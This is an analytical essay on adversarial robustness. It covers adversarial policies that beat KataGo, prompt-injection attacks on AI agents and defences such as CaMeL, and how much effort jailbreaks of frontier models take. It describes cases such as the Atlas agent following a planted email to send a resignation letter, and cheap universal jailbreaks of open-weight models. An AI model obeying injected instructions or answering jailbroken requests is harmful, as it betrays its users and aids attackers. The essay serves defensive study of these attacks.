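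KataGo, published in 2019, is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

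In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It learned by playing fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

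The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and can lose the whole group at once. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

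Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor (GPU), about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that would cost about $53,000. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million. With only 50 games, the margin of error is wide, from about 58% to 84% for the last figure. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence.

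The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern. Otherwise, they might have trained a stronger Go program, which would show that KataGo was beatable but not that it had a specific weakness.

The attack took much less effort to use than to find. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. A Go expert among the researchers then studied its games and learned the method. Playing without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically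 anyone. KataGo's developer, David Wu, confirmed the weakness independently, and other players used it against several more programs. An estimate of the resources an attack requires therefore has to separate the first attacker, who may need thousands of GPU days, from everyone who learns the method afterward.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

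Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would do better. Their standard was weaker than zero exploitability. They wanted a program that a human couldn't lead into blunders no human would make, and that an attacker couldn't reliably beat after a small amount of training. They also hoped a program could overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer. The training requirement is a version of "no attack is affordable", with the budget measured in computing time.

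They first tested later KataGo networks, which had trained on many more ring positions. They also trained a copy of KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the copy, which then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they replaced the usual kind of Go network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that working from small patches might cause the trouble with large rings.

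New adversaries beat all three, as the results of Tseng and colleagues show:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

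The 91% came from a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Training the adversary that exploits it took 6% of the compute used to train the network it beat. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a newer ring attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues still found another ring attack that beat the May network in more than half of their games.

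The transformer's failure suggests that the usual network design isn't the cause. The transformer program played roughly at the level of the best humans, somewhat below KataGo, and lost a few games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, a reader who had suspected the older design conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spot never loses because of it. The poker method has less of this problem because it revisits every decision point, including those that neither player would currently choose to reach.

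Attackers found a second hole when KataGo started giving stones away, although VojtaKovarik had raised the possibility that someone might fix the first and never find another. Most of the reliable attacks, however, were variations on the ring, and human players find all the variations about equally easy to answer. So KataGo may have only a few basic weaknesses, but training on examples of a weakness hasn't removed it.

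The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack, though unevenly. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4% of games even after 1,401 GPU days. The 42% win rate at 65,536 visits came from a different adversary, the last in the nine rounds, whose training took 26% as much computing as the defended program's. Attackers with a fixed amount of computing would therefore have had less success against a program that searched more, but successful attacks were still possible.

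Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the attacker could then adapt to each defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language-model agents, finds the same advantage there and describes the attacker as always moving last. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, which would require a way to find attacks with less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate, a search method called MADRID that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an adversary.

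### What KataGo's strength had shown

KataGo has grown stronger since these tests. According to KataGo's site, its developers introduced a larger network design in May 2024, and contributors supplied strong new networks in March and April 2026. None of the site's announcements from this period mentions robustness to attacks. The site's ratings are based on about two million games, all between KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. A network could raise its rating while keeping a weakness that all its opponents share or never try to exploit. Measuring how exploitable the 2026 networks are would require a new attempt to train an adversary against them.

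Before the attack, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years as a playing partner and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. The millions of games available by 2021 were still weak evidence that people could not practically exploit KataGo, because they came from opponents who were trying to play good Go, or from KataGo itself, and a good player has little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

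So KataGo's superhuman strength against its usual opponents had shown only that nobody had attacked it. It was vulnerable throughout, and a university group could train an adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The effort required had not deterred attackers either, since apparently nobody knew there was a weakness to find. Under a definition of solved robustness that accepted this record, KataGo would have counted as robust until the week someone trained the adversary, although the program itself did not change that week.

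Bowling and colleagues had a better basis for their claim that Cepheus is nearly unexploitable. They calculated its worst case rather than inferring its security from its record against people. Visitors to its website played over 3.5 million hands against it, and it beat even the most successful fifth of the regular players, but a much more exploitable program might have had a similar record.

### From fixed rules to open-ended settings

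Robustness should be relatively easy to achieve in Go. Go programs are far better than people at the game, and an attacker can make only legal moves. A Go program's whole purpose is to withstand an opponent, so robustness doesn't compete with another goal, as it often does in image classifiers. The ring weakness is also easy to explain to a novice. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

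That conclusion is plausible, but Go may be unusual in other ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be particularly vulnerable, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* includes a similar caution. A single mistake about one large group can decide a game of Go, whereas many real tasks give a system a chance to recover. Almost all the programs tested also learned in much the same way, by playing against themselves, and other training methods may work better. One such method has approximated equilibrium play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. A game's size alone therefore doesn't rule out training towards an equilibrium, although nobody can calculate the exact worst case in a game that large.

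The Go result still carries over to other systems better than the poker result. It refutes the general rule that a sufficiently capable system will automatically be robust, though it is much weaker evidence of how likely any other system is to be exploitable. The success in poker depends on conditions that open-ended settings usually lack. Bowling and colleagues could list every decision and assign a value to every outcome, and their game had only two players, with directly opposed interests. With three players, two can cooperate against the third, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its user a particular result.

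The rules also exclude attacks that would be possible in the real world. The calculation for Cepheus covers an opponent with unlimited betting skill, but not one who breaks into the computer and reads its cards, which would be cheating. An attacker who wants to steal from a real company has no reason to follow such rules, so the company's defenders have to decide which attacks their threat model should cover.

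Researchers have borrowed training by competition for language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The automated attack PAIR succeeded 45% of the time against the original model and 7.2% of the time against the trained defender. For another attack, GCG, the rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Like the win rates in Go, these rates are only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody can search all possible texts for the best attack.

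In the Go experiments, KataGo also stayed fixed while the adversary played as many practice games as it needed, an advantage that not every real attacker will have. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that change while an attacker is still learning. The operator of an online service, for example, might notice thousands of strange failures and repair the system before the attacker had perfected the method. Such repairs wouldn't help if attackers could practise on their own copy, as they could with KataGo, or if the first successful attack did irreversible damage.

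## AI agents that read hostile text

An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools, so it can send messages, open web pages or edit files as well as answer questions. An agent that handles email takes in text from anyone who knows the address, whereas an attacker can influence a Go program only through legal moves. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working for its user, and the agent follows them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

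OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's testing of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

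### Why the model has no firm boundary

The name "prompt injection" comes from an older attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Web developers can reliably prevent this by writing the command in advance and sending the visitor's text separately, so the database cannot treat that text as a command.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from all of them. If a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV that contains a hidden request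 for approval, the model receives both requests in the same form.

Developers can mark the CV as untrusted or train the model to give untrusted text less authority. The model is then less likely to obey the hidden text, but it still might. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its privileges can trick it into using them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He bases this on how the models work, not on a proof.

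### Reducing the risk instead of removing it

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the same month, writing in its post on Atlas that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, agrees, writing in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of technical problem you solve and move on from.

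To find attacks before anyone else does, OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections. The model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the Atlas agent would react, and the model revises its proposal, often several times. The model has found attacks that lead the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore these attacks and ships the new version to users.

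KataGo's defenders went through much the same cycle, and new adversaries kept beating KataGo. OpenAI is in a better position because its attacking model can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and because OpenAI can repair the agent while an outside attacker is still experimenting. But an outsider could still find a vulnerability first.

In the December post, OpenAI therefore gives up on "no attack exists". Its stated aims combine two weaker claims. Raising the cost of exploitation is a step towards "no attack is affordable", but OpenAI specifies neither an attacker nor a budget, so nobody can check whether it has succeeded. Reducing "real-world risk" is a softer version of "no attack happens", because that risk depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. OpenAI could reduce it by blocking more attacks, but it would also fall if criminals switched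 to more profitable activities.

By March 2026, the emphasis had moved to limiting the damage from attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers had reported the year before, which looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring. It worked 50% of the time in testing with one user request. OpenAI says filters rarely catch attacks like this because recognising them is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

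The post compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, and perhaps make threats, so a separate system limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI recommends giving the agent the same limits a person in the same job would have.

A hard limit again allows the strongest kind of claim, a worst-case bound, but for the whole system instead of the model. If the refund software never pays more than $50 per conversation, no message can get more than that out of one conversation, even if nobody knows which messages would fool the agent. In the bound given earlier, ε is $50, and ordinary software enforces it.

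Some of OpenAI's measures are less firm. Safe Url, for instance, tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it. This works only if Safe Url detects the leak and, when it asks for approval, the user reads the question.

David C also wants limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, but he starts from the harsher assumption that a designer should expect the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the owner would let the stranger do.

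The two positions differ most on what to do about the remaining risk. OpenAI sells a general-purpose browser agent and advises users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He would reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but his design rule comes close to assuming that every attempt succeeds. A system that is safe under that assumption stays safe when attackers become more numerous or more skilled.

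### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Experiments give good support to this pessimism about the models themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

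The earlier tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search programs. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They used automated methods that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and improve the attack, and they also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks the untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Four other defences are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the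 time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time to check whether the tool calls came from the user's request. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't measure the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. For the detectors, the search also used the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The experiments therefore show that successful attacks on these defences exist, but leave open whether a real attacker would have the resources to find one.

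The human results suggest, however, that finding successful attacks isn't expensive. Participants found 265 against the defence that marks untrusted text and 178 against the one that repeats the request. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, often with limited feedback. A state or a large criminal group could easily afford to recruit a few hundred people.

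### Restricting what untrusted text can do

All 12 defences are meant to make the model notice or resist hostile text, or to catch what gets past it. CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that hostile text will fool any model that reads it, so it does not let that model decide what the agent does.

The idea goes back to a proposal that the programmer Simon Willison made in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model, the privileged model, sees only this request. It writes a short program:

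1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask a second model to extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

The second, quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return an address. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the email can't add one because the privileged model never reads it.

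An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. Willison's original proposal didn't prevent this, but CaMeL does by tracking where each piece of data came from. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from an untrusted email. Before sending anything, it checks a rule such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address isn't on the trusted list, the software can refuse to send or ask the user.

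*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the main guarantee, which security engineers call control-flow integrity. The agent can carry out only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

This is a claim that no attack can cause one kind of failure. Like the certificates for image classifiers, it covers nothing outside its stated scope. Within that scope, it holds however cleverly someone words the email, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But it does depend on the user's request being honest and on the software that enforces the plan being correct. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make strong guarantees about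 information flow hard to establish.

#### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary office-type tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker interferes. When *SecureClaw* (2026) compared several defences on it, no attack succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The paper tested an adapted version of CaMeL and proposes a competing system, so the score of 29 may understate what CaMeL can do.

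The loss in completed tasks should shrink as models get better at planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models of different strengths on tasks that several agents share, and the loss tended to be smaller for stronger models and was modest for the strongest.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded (62 of 109 tasks). On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 tasks, or 28%.

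Some jobs don't fit the design. If the user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, so nobody can plan them without reading it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept that a family of such designs prevents agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

#### What CaMeL leaves open

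Hostile text can still corrupt the data inside a legitimate plan, for example by making a summary false. Rules about where data may go prevent some of the harm, but someone has to write and maintain them. The CaMeL paper says that the system doesn't fully solve prompt injection, and mentions both this burden and the risk that users grow tired of approval requests. Willison worries that such users will approve everything.

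The rules also apply to one action at a time, so CaMeL has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole sequence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the complete plan before it runs and sends it back for repair if it breaks such a rule.

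For agents that use a screen, even the rules are hard to write, because the same click may close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker could disguise an advertisement so that the agent took a branch meant for something harmless. They tried two ways of double-checking what the agent saw, and their attacks got past both.

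The guarantee can also fail when agents give work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated, and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent send private data about job applicants to an outsider, although every agent kept to its own plan.

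On a benchmark for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. That average would hardly have revealed the gap between agents, but an attack designed to exploit the gap succeeded. An extension that passes trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0% and, more importantly, closed the gap by design.

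### Measured success rates in 2026

Most agents in use don't have CaMeL's restrictions and depend partly on the model resisting hostile text. Anthropic publishes more figures on this resistance than its competitors. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 covered four kinds of use, and some tests showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 had a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

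The figures below come from VentureBeat's reports on Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 and from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is an outside security firm.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
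| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, before safeguards | 31% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
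| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests differ, so comparisons between rows are rough, but the improvement is probably real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model's largest gains in agent safety tests were against prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing.

An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others. An attacker who can choose among them would look for the easy ones. Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, with an attacker who had 100 attempts in each test environment. These figures are the share of all attacks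 that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded, so they can't be compared with the 63%.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and real attackers will look for whatever the scenarios missed. Anthropic does test against adaptive attackers, so its result is better evidence than the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned, but it would be stronger if outsiders had tried as hard and failed.

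### Injections on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, with a fourth researcher, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for prompt injections that people had actually planted (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million addresses. Two further sources brought the total to roughly 15,400 injections.

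About 81% of the injections in the archive came from the sites' own operators, not from criminals. Some operators wanted to detect AI programs or keep them from using their content, and others wanted a better write-up of their business. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. When Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time if they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time if the page kept its structure.

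Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI programs away. It saw few injections intended to steal data, and those were crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not publish the underlying counts.

Both searches started from lists of typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would miss an injection written like normal business correspondence. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly take that form. The searches also didn't cover private email, and Google notes that its archive leaves out most social media. They are good evidence that crude injections are rare on the public web, but much weaker evidence about skilled ones.

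Low numbers of attacks are weak evidence that agents are robust. Google thinks the numbers are low because attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and because hijacked agents often couldn't carry out the malicious task reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

### Does the comparison with scams lower the standard?

People expect a bank's website to reject database commands typed into a form, but they accept that fraudsters will sometimes fool its staff, because no training can fully prevent that. Comparing prompt injection with scams therefore treats it as a risk to tolerate rather than a flaw that engineers must fix. Willison rejects that tolerance for software. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks useless, because attackers will work to find the remaining 1%.

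Agents also fail differently from people. A fraudster has to deceive clerks one by one, and a clerk who realises what happened can warn the others. Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so an attacker with an ordinary account can test an attack on one copy before using it on others.

The best reply is that OpenAI uses the comparison to decide how much power an agent should have, not how often it may fail. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. An employer who limits the refunds staff can issue isn't excusing gullibility, because the limit works whether or not a worker is gullible. It also gives more protection than another round of training would.

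This reply works for the March post if the limits account for people copying the same message. A limit of $50 per conversation keeps the loss from one dishonest customer small, but the same message sent in 100,000 conversations could cost $5 million. The company would also need a limit on total refunds and a way to detect repeated use of the message.

The reply works less well for the December post, where the comparison with scams helps explain why a complete solution is unlikely. A complete solution may be unlikely for the model, but CaMeL shows that developers can rule out some attacks on the system around it, much as web developers did with SQL injection, if they accept an agent that does less. The usual fallback is to ask the user before anything important happens, but users can be scammed too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when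 he was tired and jet-lagged.

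## Safeguards against misuse, measured by the attacker's effort

Some users want help that a chatbot's developer has decided to refuse, for example with making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Here the attacker is the user, and the victims may never have used the chatbot. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and many add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Testers look above all for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a given model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Someone planning a serious attack would have many questions, and with a universal jailbreak they would not need a new trick for each one.

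A developer would be unwise to claim that no jailbreak exists for a model, because skilled testers who look for one usually find it. A test that recorded only whether they succeeded would give most models the same result, so it couldn't show a developer whether a year's work on safeguards had achieved anything. Testers therefore record how much time, skill and money the jailbreak took. The claim that "no attack is affordable" needs this kind of evidence.

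### Ten minutes, then seven hours

Much of the best evidence is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's government testers pose as attackers and try to get AI systems to give answers that break a company's rules. By then they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

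The institute compared the effort needed to break two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400. A criminal group could easily pay that if it could find an expert willing to help. The extra effort required protects mostly against people who lack the skill and can't hire someone who has it. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own tester did.

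The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to a summary of the talk. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Like the Go results, this counts against the hope that models will become robust just by becoming more capable.

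The institute's testers have continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. They also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety document. OpenAI said it had blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Finding a jailbreak within hours is no improvement on the seven hours it took in 2025, though safeguards for biology and for hacking aren't directly comparable.

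OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate measures how a model handles existing attacks, not how long an attacker would need to find one that works.

### Anthropic's classifiers

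Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, separate models that check a conversation and can stop it. One checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the main model generates it and can cut it off partway. To train the classifiers, Anthropic starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content and has a language model generate examples of both. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

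Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the design in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get ten forbidden questions answered with a single method, known as a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. If successes came at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would suggest, with 95% confidence, that a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours on average.

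That prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A revised version blocked about 95% of computer-generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

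A later version, which Anthropic presented in January 2026, evaluates the answer together with the question. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a check that uses more. Anthropic reported that this version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours.

An effort figure means little unless readers know whose effort it measures. The thousands of hours are a crowd's total, which includes beginners, false starts and many people trying the same idea, whereas the UK institute's seven hours are an expert's time. The larger figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger safeguard. The report on trends doesn't name the two systems it covers, so nobody can use it to check Anthropic's numbers.

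### The price of a jailbreak

FAR AI, the organisation behind the 2023 definition, has tried to make the comparison fairer by running the same attacks on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. The last column gives the average cost of finding a universal combination by random search.

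| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made attacks much more effective on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-chosen ones. Random attacks did best in the same areas as expert-chosen ones, so the experts had mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

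The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what someone would spend searching at random with FAR AI's software. The true figure could be far higher, and such a search might never succeed. Another kind of attack could be cheaper. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 and described as producing universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". So FAR AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict the institute's success against GPT-5.6 before its launch.

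Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is more pessimistic about Anthropic's models. He ran hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, covering 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable". His tests covered a much wider range of harms than FAR AI's, and companies defend some categories far better than others. Getting one harmful answer is also easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of the requests in an area.

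Some models can be misused with almost no effort. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks that a low-skill attacker could carry out succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

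DeepSeek could block that jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove the refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, tested 13 models altered in this way, and all failed its safety test, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). The organisation's researchers say that leading models can lose their safeguards within three days. They want developers to measure how hard the safeguards are to remove before releasing a model and to publish the result.

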